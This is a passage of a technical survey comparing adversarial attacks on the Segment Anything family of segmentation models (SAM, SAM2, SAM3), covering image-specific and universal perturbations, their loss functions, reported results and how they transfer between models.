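| 8/255 | 7.33% |

The smallest change that an ordinary image file can store removed 43 of the 60 points. Allowing changes eight times as large removed only nine more.

Croce and Hein tried adding clicks, up to four on the object together with four off it, but in most of their pictures SAM still failed to outline the object, especially at 8/255. Masks from box prompts were also mostly useless, and the damage was greatest for small and medium-sized objects. The exception was a box around the whole image, which makes SAM segment the background on a clean picture. The attacks could not completely erase that mask.

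They also attacked SEEM, a promptable model that accepts text and audio as well as clicks and boxes, and that can label a whole scene with 133 classes. Its image encoder also works without the prompt. At 1/255, the attack changed the predicted classes and visibly damaged the masks for text prompts, whatever the size of the object. Some original outlines were still recognisable at the smallest budgets and disappeared at larger ones. The results for boxes and for SEEM are example pictures without scores, so they establish that the attack reaches these prompts but not how often it succeeds. (Croce and Hein also built a universal version of the attack, which the next section covers.)

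### Pulling the embedding towards a target

Croce and Hein's objective rewards any departure from the clean embedding, wherever it leads. Zheng and colleagues give the attack a destination, the embedding of a second photograph:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x_{\text{target}})\|_2^2$$

If this distance reached zero, the decoder would receive the same embedding for both photographs and return the same mask for any given prompt. The attacker knows the model but not the prompt. A budget of 8/255 does not allow zero distance, but the attack reduced the distance enough to reach the IoU of 75.7% mentioned earlier, compared with 47.0% for the version with 100 source clicks. Two alternatives to the squared error performed almost as well, scoring 74.5% and 75.5%.

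Zheng and colleagues regard the two versions as routes to the same goal, since an attack that produced the target's masks for every click would in effect have copied the target's embedding. One possible reason for the large gap is that the click version requires a score of 40 at every pixel inside the target mask and −10 at every pixel outside, for all source clicks at once. Perhaps no embedding can meet that requirement, which is stricter than producing the right masks. The target photograph's own embedding does produce the right masks, by construction.

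A random photograph may be a poor target for an attacker who only wants to ruin masks, because its layout may not differ enough from the original image's. *Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation* therefore builds the target by warping the original. In the first of two stages, the attack, named UAD, gives every pixel a displacement and adjusts these displacements over 40 rounds so that the warped image has a different structure but stays smooth within each part. It combines several such warps into a patchwork.

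A warp is useful only if a perturbation can reproduce its effect on the image's features, so each round also runs a four-step trial attack and penalises warps whose features the attack fails to approach. In the second stage, UAD perturbs the original image over 40 steps to move its embedding towards that of the warped image and away from its own clean embedding.

The paper compares UAD with earlier attacks on 1,000 images from SA-1B, which contain 98,875 annotated masks. It prompts SAM with random clicks and with boxes of varying size, so the test is much broader than a single well-placed click. These are the results on SAM-B, the version with the smallest encoder, when the attacker has its weights and a budget of 8/255:

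| Attack | mIoU | Masks below 50% IoU | Masks below 10% IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-SAM with many source clicks | 68.1% | 24.1% | 6.9% |
| Pushing features away (TAP) | 63.5% | 29.7% | 13.1% |
| Pulling towards another photograph | 61.4% | 32.2% | 13.0% |
| Pulling towards a warped copy (UAD) | 51.5% | 43.9% | 20.8% |

The third row is Zheng and colleagues' attack, scored here by how much it damages the original masks. Attacking features did more damage than attacking many clicks, and the warped target clearly helped. But none of these attacks came near the single-digit scores of the earlier studies, and even UAD left more than half the masks with an IoU of at least 50%.

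### Guiding the attack by regions

Liu, Shen and Zhao (2024), in *Region-Guided Attack on the Segment Anything Model*, report much stronger results with a target that looks nothing like a photograph. Their attack runs SAM's automatic mode on the clean image to find its regions, then builds the target from them. It cuts each large region into square blocks, whose sides are a tenth of the image's shorter side, and gives each block a random colour. It expands each region whose area is no larger than one block and gives it a single colour.

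The encoder turns this map into an embedding $\phi(c)$, and the attack lowers

$$L=\cos\big(\phi(T(x+\delta)),\phi(x)\big)-\cos\big(\phi(T(x+\delta)),\phi(c)\big)$$

The first term pushes the image's embedding away from its clean value and the second pulls it towards the map's embedding, so SAM should split large objects and merge small ones. $T$ is a random shift, rotation and rescaling that the attack redraws at each step. The attacker needs the model and one automatic segmentation, but no user prompt.

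On the same 1,000 images, with the same budget and 40 steps, Liu and colleagues report an mIoU of 26.6% on SAM-B. The attack pushed 72.1% of masks below an IoU of 50% and 55.2% below 10%. Their test of the components suggests that the region map is not the main reason:

| Region map | Momentum, random transformations and rescaling | mIoU | Masks below 10% IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 50.0% | 23.7% |
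| Yes | No | 45.7% | 32.8% |
| No | Yes | 30.3% | 40.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 26.9% | 55.6% |

(Momentum carries part of each step's direction over into the next. The last row differs slightly from the main result, presumably because it comes from a separate run.)

The map lowers mIoU by about four points, and the general-purpose additions lower it by about 19. The map does more to destroy masks completely, raising the share with IoU below 10% by 15 points when the other additions are present. A target helps only if it is well chosen. Replacing the map with a plain black, plain white or random-noise target gave an mIoU of 34.2%, 33.1% or 32.2%, all worse for the attacker than the 30.3% reached without a map.

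I would be careful with the comparison to earlier attacks.

Liu and colleagues' scores for the older methods match those in the UAD paper to the last digit, even in the standard deviations, so they apparently copied them instead of rerunning the attacks. Any difference in how the two groups placed prompts or scored masks would distort the ranking, and two results suggest such a difference. Liu and colleagues' attack scored 50.0% with every addition switched off, already slightly better than UAD. Random resizing improved an attack in their tests, lowering mIoU from 54.6% to 33.5%, but adding it to UAD weakened that attack, raising mIoU from 51.5% to 56.7%.

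Liu and colleagues also expect the method to work less well when regions overlap, such as layers of tissue in a medical image, and when the attack must shift a boundary by a small, precise amount.

### Hiding one region from every click

An attacker who wants to hide one object has an easier task, because only clicks on or near that object matter. Shen and colleagues lay a regular grid of clicks over a chosen rectangle and average Attack-SAM's clipped loss over those clicks. Their attacker knows the model and roughly where the user will click, but not the exact point. The attack goes through the mask decoder, so it belongs with the many-click methods rather than the attacks on the embedding.

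They tested it on SAM-B with one random click inside the rectangle, which was unlikely to fall on a grid point. The mIoU was 3.0% at a budget of 2/255, 1.8% at 4/255, 1.5% at 8/255 and 1.3% at 16/255. Attacking only the rectangle's centre with Attack-SAM gave 20.6% at 2/255, so the grid matters most when the budget is small. A denser grid also worked better in a variant built to transfer to other models, where the mIoU was 9.0% with clicks 50 pixels apart and 12.7% with clicks 80 pixels apart.

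These scores are lower than the 9.7% that Zhang and colleagues reached with 400 clicks over a whole image. One would expect this if clicks on different objects require conflicting changes to the image, since a small rectangle contains fewer objects. Shen and colleagues tested only clicks, so a user who draws a box around the hidden object might still recover it.

### Channels that matter for both clicks and boxes

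Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust SAM*, look for a perturbation that defeats clicks and boxes together. They start from the 256 channels of the embedding, each of which holds one number for every location. They set one channel at a time to zero, run the decoder with a click and with a box, and record how much each mask changes. They then list the five most influential channels for each prompt type and attack the channels that appear on both lists. If $C$ is this shared set and $f_i$ is channel $i$, the attack lowers

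$$L=\sum_{i\in C}\|f_i(x+\delta)+f_i(x)\|_2^2$$

The loss is zero when every shared channel has the opposite sign from its clean value. The attacker needs the model and uses sample prompts to choose the channels, but the optimisation uses only the encoder.

Long and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the click's mask and the box's mask both fall below an IoU of 50% with their clean versions. They compared it with attacks that optimise for a click alone or a box alone, using 20 steps each. The table gives the success rates on SAM for photographs from three datasets, at budgets of 8/255 and 16/255:

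| What the attack optimises for | COCO, 8 | COCO, 16 | VOC, 8 | VOC, 16 | SA-1B, 8 | SA-1B, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A click | 2.8% | 11.4% | 5.4% | 8.3% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| A box | 12.8% | 35.7% | 19.1% | 44.4% | 33.4% | 44.5% |
| Shared channels | 15.7% | 60.2% | 30.3% | 62.9% | 36.2% | 75.6% |

Attacks on a box prompt defeated both box and click prompts fairly often, while attacks on a click prompt almost never did. A box gives the decoder the object's extent, so a perturbation probably has to do more damage to overcome it, and some of that damage also affects click prompts.

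The shared-channel attack was the strongest throughout, but its lead came mostly at 16/255, twice the usual budget. On SA-1B at 8/255, it beat the box attack by less than three percentage points. At 4/255, it succeeded on only 5.7% of COCO images and 20.4% of SA-1B images. SAM 2 was harder to attack, with success rates of 33% to 37% at 16/255. In example videos, the attack made SAM 2 track a race car's wheels instead of the car, and a skateboard instead of the man riding it.

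Long and colleagues did not test the obvious alternative, an attack on all 256 channels such as Croce and Hein's, so their results do not show whether selecting channels is better than disturbing the whole embedding. The second half of their paper proposes a defence, which a later section covers.

### When the model never separates image from prompt

Encoder attacks work because SAM processes the image before it reads the prompt. Some promptable models, such as Painter and SegGPT, have no such stage. Their prompt is an example photograph with its coloured segmentation, which they process together with the new photograph. The example determines both what the network segments and which colours it uses. An attacker who doesn't know the example has to choose a stand-in, so the attack again has to transfer from one prompt to another.

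Hu, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Only Prompt-Agnostic Attacks on Visual In-Context Learning*, study an attacker with no access to weights or gradients, who can only submit images and examples and see the coloured output. The attacker uses the photograph under attack as its own example. They first segment the clean photograph with any suitable prompt, then optimise against the pair formed by the photograph and its segmentation. The loss pulls the objects' colours in the output towards the background colour, so that the objects disappear from it.

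They compared this with using a random example of the same kind, and tested both on ten examples not used in the attack. At 16/255, with outputs that colour each object separately, SegGPT kept 91.8% of its foreground pixels when the attacker used a random example and 15.5% when the attacker used the photograph itself. The difference was smaller for Painter, which kept 62.7% and 46.0% respectively. Each attack used about 39,000 queries, which a commercial service might notice or charge for.

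The attack's goal mattered as much as the example. When Hu and colleagues kept the self-made example but only pushed the output away from its clean value, SegGPT kept 99.7% of its foreground. They did not test SAM, and an attacker who has SAM's encoder does not need a stand-in prompt. For an attacker who can only query a promptable model, though, the results suggest that an attack built with one source prompt matched to the image can transfer well, without adding hundreds of prompts.

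### Does a damaged embedding mean a damaged mask?

Croce and Hein reason that a sufficiently altered embedding will be useless for precise masks, whatever the prompt. Mathematics guarantees only the converse. Let $s_P(h)$ be the scores the decoder computes from embedding $h$ and prompt $P$. If the decoder amplifies changes by at most a factor $K$, then

$$\|s_P(h')-s_P(h)\|\le K\,\|h'-h\|$$

A small change to the embedding can therefore do only limited damage to the scores, but a large change may do none. Suppose the decoder scored a location with the fixed vector $w=(1,0)$ and the clean features there were (3, 0). Changing them to (3, 10) moves them a distance of 10 but leaves the score at 3. Changing them to (−1, 0) moves them only 4 but lowers the score to −1, which removes the pixel from the mask. Under Croce and Hein's objective, the first change counts as the better attack.

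Long and colleagues' channel test indicates that SAM's decoder is more sensitive to some directions than to others. In their example, a few channels affected the mask much more than the rest, and how much a channel mattered depended on whether the prompt was a click or a box. An attack that maximises total distance weights all channels equally, so it may use part of its perturbation budget on channels that barely affect the mask.

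The clearest failure in the UAD comparison is TAP. Much like Croce and Hein's attack, TAP pushes features away from their clean values, and *Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation* confirms that TAP substantially changes the attacked model's features. Yet about 70% of the masks kept an IoU of at least 50%, and the mIoU was 63.5%, compared with Croce and Hein's 7.3% at the same budget.

Part of that gap must come from the tests. Attack-SAM with 400 clicks left 9.7% in Zhang and colleagues' own experiment, while the many-click version left 68.1% in the UAD comparison, so the second test seems to be harder for every kind of attack. The UAD comparison includes boxes, which help SAM more than clicks do. On clean SA-1B images, Long and colleagues measured an mIoU of 94.0% with boxes and only 32.0% with clicks. The comparison also covers about 99 masks per image, while Croce and Hein used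 about six, all fairly large. Croce and Hein ran their attack for 100 adaptive steps, and the UAD comparison used 40 fixed ones. Nobody has run both attacks on the same masks and prompts, so we don't know how much each difference contributes.

The exceptions Croce and Hein report suggest that the attack is less effective for prompts and objects that require little information from the embedding. A box around the whole image already gives the decoder the region to segment, and the perturbation cannot change that information because the prompt encoder does not process the image. The masks of some large areas of uniform colour also survived at a budget of 1/255, but not at larger budgets.

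The attack also weakens when SAM computes more than one embedding per image. When SAM's automatic mode also used its optional zoomed-in crops, it could still segment several objects, especially small ones, in some of the attacked images. Croce and Hein suspect that the distortion of the embedding depends on the combined effect of all the perturbation's pixels, so the part inside a single crop has less effect. They therefore changed the attack to use a random crop in 80% of its steps, with sides between 30% and 90% of the original. The new version damaged the masks from the crops more but was slightly less effective in the standard mode.

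## Universal perturbations, from SAM to SAM2 and SAM3

A universal perturbation has to work on images the attacker has never seen, so it can only exploit weaknesses that the encoder has on most images. A perturbation computed for a single image can also exploit weaknesses specific to that image.

### Training one perturbation on many images

Croce and Hein turned their embedding attack into a universal one by adding up the distances over $n$ training images:

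$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\phi(x_i+\delta)-\phi(x_i)\|_2^2$$

For a small perturbation, the embedding of image $i$ changes by about $J_i\delta$, where $J_i$ is the matrix of derivatives at that image. The sum is then roughly

$$\delta^\top\Big(\sum_i J_i^\top J_i\Big)\delta$$

No image can contribute a negative amount, so the images do not cancel one another, but the best pattern for one image may not be the best for all of them. Suppose pattern A moves one image's embedding by 10 and another's by 1, while pattern B moves both by 8. An attack on the first image alone would use A, but the universal attack uses B because its squared distances add up to $64+64=128$, compared with $100+1=101$ for A.

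Croce and Hein used 100 training images. At each step they drew ten at random, computed the gradient for each and divided it by its length, so that no single image could dominate the sum. They then added the ten gradients and took a PGD step. Drawing new images each time keeps the perturbation from fitting a few images too closely, but it also rules out APGD, which needs a fixed objective to adapt its step size. They stored the perturbation at one resolution and stretched it to each image's size.

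They tested the result on the same 589 masks from ADE20K as their image-specific attack, none of which came from the training images:

| Budget | Image-specific | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 59.86% | 59.86% |
| 1/255 | 16.71% | 58.98% |
| 2/255 | 11.63% | 45.09% |
| 4/255 | 9.42% | 20.08% |
| 8/255 | 7.33% | 11.24% |

At a perturbation budget of 1/255, the universal perturbation did almost nothing, but at 8/255 it came within four points of the image-specific one. The universal perturbation at 8/255 did about as much damage as the image-specific one at 2/255, so in this experiment an attacker needed roughly four times the budget to get the same effect with a single perturbation for all images.

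Croce and Hein also trained a perturbation on SA-1B for 500 steps and tried it in SAM's automatic mode. On most unseen images, SAM produced almost no masks, and on some it produced many small ones that matched no object. Training on a second set of 100 images gave similar results. Croce and Hein suggest people might use such perturbations to protect the photographs they publish from automatic processing.

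### Treating the perturbation as a picture

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SAM Meets UAP*, first tried a more direct method, running Attack-SAM with a different training image at every step. They tested the resulting perturbation on 100 unseen SA-1B images with random clicks. With a budget of 10/255, the mIoU with SAM's clean masks was 59.50%. Random noise of the same strength gave 86.97%, so the training had helped, but most masks were still recognisable. Training on a single image reduced the mIoU on that image to 0.0%, but the perturbation did not work on others.

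They suspect that the changing target caused the failure, since each new image brings a new clean mask for the attack to move away from. Their alternative never refers to a clean mask. It treats the perturbation as a picture in its own right and uses *contrastive learning*, a training method that pulls the features of related inputs together and pushes those of unrelated inputs apart:

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{q\cdot k_+/\tau}}{e^{q\cdot k_+/\tau}+\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j/\tau}}$$

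Here $q$ is the encoder's output for the perturbation alone, $k_+$ is its output for an altered version of the perturbation, and each $k_j$ is its output for an ordinary photograph. All vectors have length 1, and the constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar vectors. The attacker lowers $L$, which makes the perturbation's features stable under the alteration and unlike those of photographs.

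The choice of alteration decided whether the attack worked:

| How the attack alters the perturbation | mIoU on unseen images |
|---|---|
| Cropping and resizing it | 85.11% |
| Adding random noise | 81.14% |
| Cutting out a square | 75.48% |
| Shifting its colours | 61.64% |
| Adding a photograph | 15.01% |

Adding a photograph to the perturbation imitates what happens in the attack. Suppose the perturbation alone has features (1, 0) and a photograph of a dog has features (0, 1). With $\tau=1$ and one photograph, the loss is 0.69 if the two together give (0, 1), so that the perturbation has no effect on the features, and 0.31 if they give (1, 0), so that the dog has none. A perturbation that overrides the features of most photographs gives SAM's decoder much the same embedding for all of them.

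Han and colleagues also noticed that the attacked masks shrank when they prompted SAM with a click and grew when they used a box.

Their explanation for the failure of the direct method is probably incomplete. Croce and Hein also changed the images at every step and compared each one with its own clean embedding, yet their perturbation worked, so a changing target doesn't by itself make the method fail. Attack-SAM's loss may work poorly here because it depends on one mask for one click, while a loss on the embedding involves the whole image.

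### DarkSAM

*DarkSAM*, by Zhou and colleagues, does use SAM's masks, but it merges several of them into one target. For each training image, the attack draws ten random prompts and combines the resulting masks into a rough map of everything in the picture that SAM treats as an object. If $F$ is the set of pixels inside this map, $B$ the set outside it and $c$ a positive constant, the attack lowers

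$$\sum_{u\in F}\big(s(u)+c\big)^2+\sum_{u\in B}\big(s(u)-c\big)^2$$

The first sum pushes object pixels out of the masks, and the second pulls background pixels in. A further term splits the image into coarse structure and fine texture with a wavelet transform, then rewards changes to the texture and penalises changes to the structure. Zhou and colleagues chose this because earlier research had found that SAM relies more on texture than on shape.

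They trained each perturbation on 100 images with a budget of 10/255 and tested it on 2,000 others, using SAM's smallest encoder. The table gives the mIoU with human annotations or, for SA-1B, with the dataset's own masks. Each attacked score is an average over four perturbations, one trained on each dataset:

| Test images | Clicks, no attack | Clicks, attacked | Boxes, no attack | Boxes, attacked |
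|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | 65.39% | 2.91% | 74.59% | 10.15% |
| COCO | 62.79% | 6.88% | 79.00% | 16.88% |
| Cityscapes | 50.70% | 0.22% | 64.60% | 3.28% |
| SA-1B | 77.21% | 7.63% | 89.41% | 11.33% |

The attack was weaker than average in some cases. Perturbations trained on Cityscapes street scenes left an mIoU of 22% with clicks and 26% with boxes on COCO's more varied photographs. Training on a narrow set of images probably captures less of the encoder's behaviour on other kinds of scene.

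In these tests, the perturbations were trained with the same kind of prompt that the user later supplied. Perturbations trained with boxes also worked well against clicks, lowering mIoU by 46 to 66 points on average, depending on the test images. Those trained with clicks lowered it by 22 to 54 points against boxes. Long and colleagues also found that image-specific attacks trained with boxes worked better against clicks than the reverse.

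Zhou and colleagues also adapted five older methods to the universal setting. With click prompts, none lowered mIoU by more than 13.2 points on any dataset, while DarkSAM lowered it by 51 to 77. One of the five, Attack-SAM, thus failed as a universal attack in both studies. DarkSAM's success rose as the number of random clicks per image increased from one to ten, then declined, perhaps because the merged masks from many clicks cover too much of the image to pick out its objects.

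### Why these attacks weaken on SAM2

*Vanish into Thin Air*, by much of the DarkSAM team, tested DarkSAM and four other attacks on two video datasets with perturbations of up to 10/255. DarkSAM lowered SAM's performance by 98% of its original value but SAM2's by only 22%.

The paper offers two explanations. SAM2 uses the user's prompt from the first frame throughout the video, and its memory supplies features from earlier frames. In the paper's example images, perturbing a single frame in the middle of a video did little damage, because SAM2 could still use clean memories to identify the object. Perturbing the earlier frames instead visibly degraded the mask in the current frame.

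Memory cannot fully explain this resistance, because SAM2 also resisted DarkSAM on still images, where the memory is empty. Averaged over three datasets, SAM2's mIoU under DarkSAM was about 59% on videos and 61% on single frames from them. Without an attack, it was above 76%. SAM2's encoder is also a different network from SAM's and was trained on different data, which the paper mentions as a possible source of robustness.

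The paper's own attack, UAP-SAM2, trains one perturbation for all frames of all videos. To avoid depending on a particular prompt, it divides each frame into 256 regions and places a random prompt in each. It then combines three aims:

- It pushes the scores of object pixels towards the background, much as DarkSAM does.
- It moves the encoder's features for each perturbed frame away from the average features of several altered copies of the clean frame, and towards those of frames from other videos.
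- It lowers the cosine similarity between the features of consecutive perturbed frames, so that the memory no longer matches what SAM2 sees next.

Every frame carries the same perturbation, so the third aim can succeed only if small changes between consecutive frames cause large changes in the encoder's output. In the paper's measurements, similarity to both the neighbouring frames and the first frame fell as the video went on.

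On the smallest version of SAM2, perturbations trained with clicks gave these results. The last column shows the best of seven rival methods on each dataset:

| Test data | UAP-SAM2 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube-VOS videos | 37.03% | 42.59% |
| DAVIS videos | 42.47% | 52.34% |
| MOSE videos | 33.67% | 50.80% |
| YouTube-VOS frames | 27.54% | 50.05% |
| DAVIS frames | 48.45% | 48.56% |
| MOSE frames | 50.13% | 53.52% |

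UAP-SAM2 clearly outperformed rival attacks on all three video datasets, but on single frames it did so only on YouTube-VOS. Even at its best, it left SAM2 far more usable than DarkSAM left the original SAM. When UAP-SAM2 was trained with box prompts instead, two of the seven rival attacks did more damage on the MOSE frames.

### Making the tracker follow something else

UAP-SAM2 is designed to make objects vanish from SAM2's masks. DistractAttack, from *Distractors are the Real Enemy* (Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues, 2026), is instead designed to make SAM2 follow a *distractor*, another region that resembles the target. It is not universal, because the attacker optimises the perturbation for a particular video, using its initial box or mask. The attacker optimises either one perturbation for all the video's frames or one for the first frame alone.

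The attack runs SAM2 on the clean and perturbed videos in parallel and looks for three kinds of distractors: regions whose features resemble the target's, alternative masks that the decoder produced but did not select, and regions outside the target that receive much of the decoder's attention. It records the distractors that recur over time. The loss lowers the target's scores, raises the scores of the recurring distractors, and makes the target's features more like theirs.

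Gebremedhin and colleagues tested the attack on 104 videos with the largest version of SAM2.1. Tracking quality is the average IoU between the tracked box and the correct one. The last two columns give the share of frames with a visible target in which SAM2 marked only the wrong place or returned an empty mask. UAP-SAM2 here also optimised for the individual video or frame:

| Attack | Tracking quality | Wrong place | Empty mask |
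|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.836 | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| UAP-SAM2, all frames, 8/255 | 0.689 | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| DistractAttack, all frames, 8/255 | 0.420 | 10.8% | 15.8% |
| UAP-SAM2, first frame, 4/255 | 0.245 | 1.4% | 50.5% |
| DistractAttack, first frame, 4/255 | 0.076 | 9.3% | 65.7% |

Perturbing only the first frame did much more damage than perturbing all 100, even with half the perturbation budget. *Vanish into Thin Air* reported that attacks computed on the first frame had little effect even at 32/255, but it tested this with DarkSAM, which had failed to spoil the mask in that frame. An attack that does spoil the mask gives SAM2 a false record of the target, and later clean frames do not replace it because SAM2 keeps its memory of the prompted frame. The perturbation also has to work on only one frame, rather than being a compromise across the whole video.

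Despite the paper's title, most of the failures were empty masks, not masks on a distractor. The distractors still helped the attack. Removing the term that raises their scores increased tracking quality under the first-frame attack from 0.076 to 0.291. Shifting support from the target towards other regions may weaken SAM2's tracking of the target even when SAM2 doesn't switch to another region.

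Gebremedhin and colleagues also trained perturbations on the first 100 frames of ten videos and tested them up to frame 1,000. Both attacks lost strength, with tracking quality rising by 28.7% under DistractAttack and 46.1% under UAP-SAM2.

### Universal Concept Disruption on SAM3

Wang and colleagues designed Universal Concept Disruption (UCD), published in August 2026, to attack the final scores of SAM3's candidates along with their masks and the image features. They trained one perturbation on 100 photographs, each with up to four phrases naming things in the picture, by lowering

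$$0.5\,L_{\text{score}}+0.15\,L_{\text{area}}+0.5\,L_{\text{overlap}}-\frac{\|F(x+\delta)-F(x)\|_2^2}{\|F(x)\|_2^2}$$

$L_{\text{score}}$ penalises high final scores among the ten best candidates. $L_{\text{area}}$ shrinks the three best masks, and $L_{\text{overlap}}$ moves them away from the clean masks. The last term has a minus sign, so the attack moves the image features $F$ away from their clean values.

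Wang and colleagues report *mask AP* (average precision), which is higher when a model finds each object with an accurate mask and ranks correct masks above false ones. Over five datasets, with a budget of 8/255, UCD lowered the average mask AP from 59.43 to 18.73. On two of the datasets, a second score, which also counts mistakes on phrases for things not in the picture, fell from 50.32 to 20.49.

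Removing the feature term weakened UCD's attack more than removing any other term. Attacking the presence score alone had little effect, leaving mask AP at 57.34, even though a low presence score can suppress every candidate at once. Attacking the candidates' own scores reduced mask AP to 37.45, and attacking the product of the two scores, as UCD does, reduced it to 18.73.

Using more phrases per training image strengthened the attack, lowering the mask AP from 46.00 with one phrase to 37.15 with two and 24.91 with three. Wang and colleagues also shuffled the phrases so that they no longer matched the images. Four mismatched phrases gave an AP of 27.71, a stronger attack than one or two correct ones, so variety seems to help even when the phrases are wrong. Training with grids of clicks gave 26.42 to 27.94, even though the test used only text.

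The same perturbation also worked on SAM3.1, a later version, without further training. It reduced average mask AP from 45.75 to 13.66, a loss of 70%, compared with 68% on SAM3. SAM3.1 keeps SAM3's text interface and presence gate, which makes it about the easiest kind of unseen target. Even so, an attacker who has trained a perturbation on one release may not need to train another when Meta publishes the next.

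Wang and colleagues also used the perturbation on 15-frame video clips, scoring only the clean frames that followed the perturbed ones. Perturbing the first frame lowered mask AP on the other 14 by 4.0 points, and perturbing the first 14 lowered mask AP on the last frame by 10.4 points. SAM3's memory therefore carries some of the damage forward, but far less than SAM2's did under DistractAttack. The two tests differ in more than the model, since UCD was trained only on still images and without access to these videos.

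### AdvPCS and the prompts that resist most

A month later, Zhou and colleagues published AdvPCS, which trains one perturbation against clicks, boxes and text together. Before each update, it looks for the prompts that are hardest to defeat. For text, a language model proposes several phrases with similar meanings. For clicks, the attack tries points on the left, in the centre and on the right of the object, and for boxes it tries a tight one and two larger ones. It keeps the candidate of each type to which SAM3 gives the highest score and optimises against those three:

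$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\max_{P}\;\text{SAM3's confidence in the object, given } x+\delta \text{ and } P$$

The loss pushes the presence score and the candidates' scores towards a probability of 1%. It also penalises differences between the three prompt types, so that the perturbation does not work mainly on the easiest one. For video, UAP-SAM2 made consecutive frames differ from each other. AdvPCS instead makes the memory's frame-to-frame changes in the perturbed video differ from those in the clean video.

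At 10/255, AdvPCS reduced the average mIoU on images from 81.65% to 2.49%, compared with 11.58% for UAP-SAM2, the next best attack. On videos, AdvPCS reduced mIoU to 18.33% and UAP-SAM2 reduced it to 29.83%.

Box prompts were the most robust, even though AdvPCS gives them five times the weight of other prompts in part of its loss. On three image datasets, the attacked mIoU averaged 5.4% with boxes and 0.4% with clicks. On the corresponding videos, the averages were 35.3% and 7.5%. Text prompts were the least robust, with an mIoU of 0.00% on videos from SA-CO, which also supplied the training frames. Unlike a box, a text prompt does not give the object's location, so SAM3 has to find the object from the damaged features.

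Extra clicks also restored some of the lost quality. On videos, mIoU under attack rose from 7.5% with one click to 20.6% with four.

### Why two studies disagree about UAP-SAM2

Both SAM3 studies tested UAP-SAM2 as a rival method and reached opposite verdicts. Wang and colleagues found it almost harmless, while Zhou and colleagues ranked it second. Their set-ups and results on images were as follows:

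| | August study (UCD) | September study (AdvPCS) |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 8/255 | 10/255 |
| Training data | 100 photographs | 1,500 video frames |
| Training length | One pass, two updates per image | 15 passes |
| Test prompts | Text | Clicks, boxes and text |
| Score | Mask AP | mIoU with annotations |
| No attack | 59.43 | 81.65% |
| DarkSAM | 59.52 | 74.30% |
| Region attack of Shen and colleagues | 58.46 | 23.01% |
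| UAP-SAM2 | 56.82 | 11.58% |
| The study's own attack | 18.73 | 2.49% |

Like UAP-SAM2, the region attack went from harmless in August to strong in September, so the cause is more likely to be the experiments than something specific to UAP-SAM2.

The perturbation that Wang and colleagues trained must have been weaker, because neither the choice of score nor the use of text prompts can explain the gap. Mask AP usually counts a mask as correct only if its IoU with the annotation is at least 50%, and it also averages over stricter thresholds, so a perturbation that left an mIoU near 12% would have ruined mask AP too. Text prompts did not protect SAM3 in August either, since UAP-SAM2 reduced the mIoU on SA-CO videos to 1.18% with text prompts in September.

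Training length is the most likely reason. The August study made 200 updates, while the September study processed 22,500 frames one at a time, in 15 passes over 1,500 frames. *Vanish into Thin Air* found that UAP-SAM2 became stable only after about ten passes over its training videos, so a single pass over 100 photographs was probably far too short. Photographs also have no consecutive frames, so UAP-SAM2's third aim serves no purpose on them.

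The smaller budget may have added to the effect. UCD itself left a mask AP of 56.73 at 4/255, 18.73 at 8/255 and 5.81 at 16/255. Because AP drops so steeply between 4/255 and 8/255, a slightly less efficient attack could still do little harm at 8/255. Budget is not the only factor, since AdvPCS, with its longer training, already did substantial damage at 4/255.

The budgets are harder to compare because they may be on different scales. Wang and colleagues give theirs "in normalized pixel units". If this means pixel values from 0 to 1, as their formulas suggest, their budget of 8/255 and the September budget of 10/255 are on the same scale. But many models rescale their input again, for example to a range from −1 to 1, which is twice as wide. On that scale, 8/255 would allow only as much change as 4/255 does on the 0-to-1 scale, and the September budget would be two and a half times as large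 as theirs.

Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. The two results are compatible if UAP-SAM2 can defeat SAM3 but needs long training to do so. Each group also chose the training schedule with its own attack in mind, and that attack ranked first in the group's comparison.

### What the comparison suggests about the encoder

The August study is more informative about which attacks work quickly. It included GRAT, a feature-based attack from *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (2024), designed to transfer to models built on SAM. With the same short training, GRAT reduced the average mask AP to 21.76, while DarkSAM left it at 59.52. GRAT has no term for SAM3's presence score or text prompts, yet UCD, which has both, did only three points better on average. This small gap and the importance of UCD's own feature term suggest that SAM3's main weakness is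 the image encoder, and that the SAM3-specific terms mostly refine an attack on the features.

Not every attack on features did well. The shared-channel attack of Long and colleagues left mask AP at 47.54, and UAP-SAM2 also has a feature term. How an attack changes the features seems to matter as much as whether it targets them.

An attack can also produce a strong universal perturbation without targeting the encoder's output. The region attack works through the scores of the predicted masks, and with the longer training of the September study it reduced SAM3's mIoU to 23.01%. DarkSAM also works through the masks, but the same training left SAM3's mIoU at 74.30%. Attacking features may simply take fewer updates, because the loss compares whole feature maps and does not depend on which masks a few prompts produce.

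## Transfer between segmentation models and to models built on SAM

The universal perturbation for SAM3 did about as much damage to SAM3.1, but the two models are closely related. Many attackers face a harder target, such as a segmentation model trained independently with a different design and different data, or a hospital's private model whose encoder began as a copy of SAM's. A perturbation transfers to an independent model only if the two networks happened to learn similar weaknesses. A model built on SAM starts with SAM's weaknesses, but further training may remove some or all of them.

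### Models trained separately

In early experiments, adversarial images almost never transferred between segmentation models. Xiao and colleagues trained three copies of one segmentation network from different starting weights, then used DAG and Houdini to make each copy label a street scene as a Hello Kitty figure. The attacked copy gave at least 96% of the pixels the desired label, but the same images rarely worked on the other two. Adversarial images did transfer between classifiers with the same architecture, so Xiao and colleagues concluded that the obstacle lies in segmentation itself. They suspected that a perturbation concentrates on certain regions, and that each network uses the areas around those regions differently.

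Their attack had a demanding goal, though, because a second network could mislabel most of a street without producing the target Hello Kitty. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer*, tried only to make the network mislabel pixels, with a perturbation budget of about 8/255, and their attack transferred much better.

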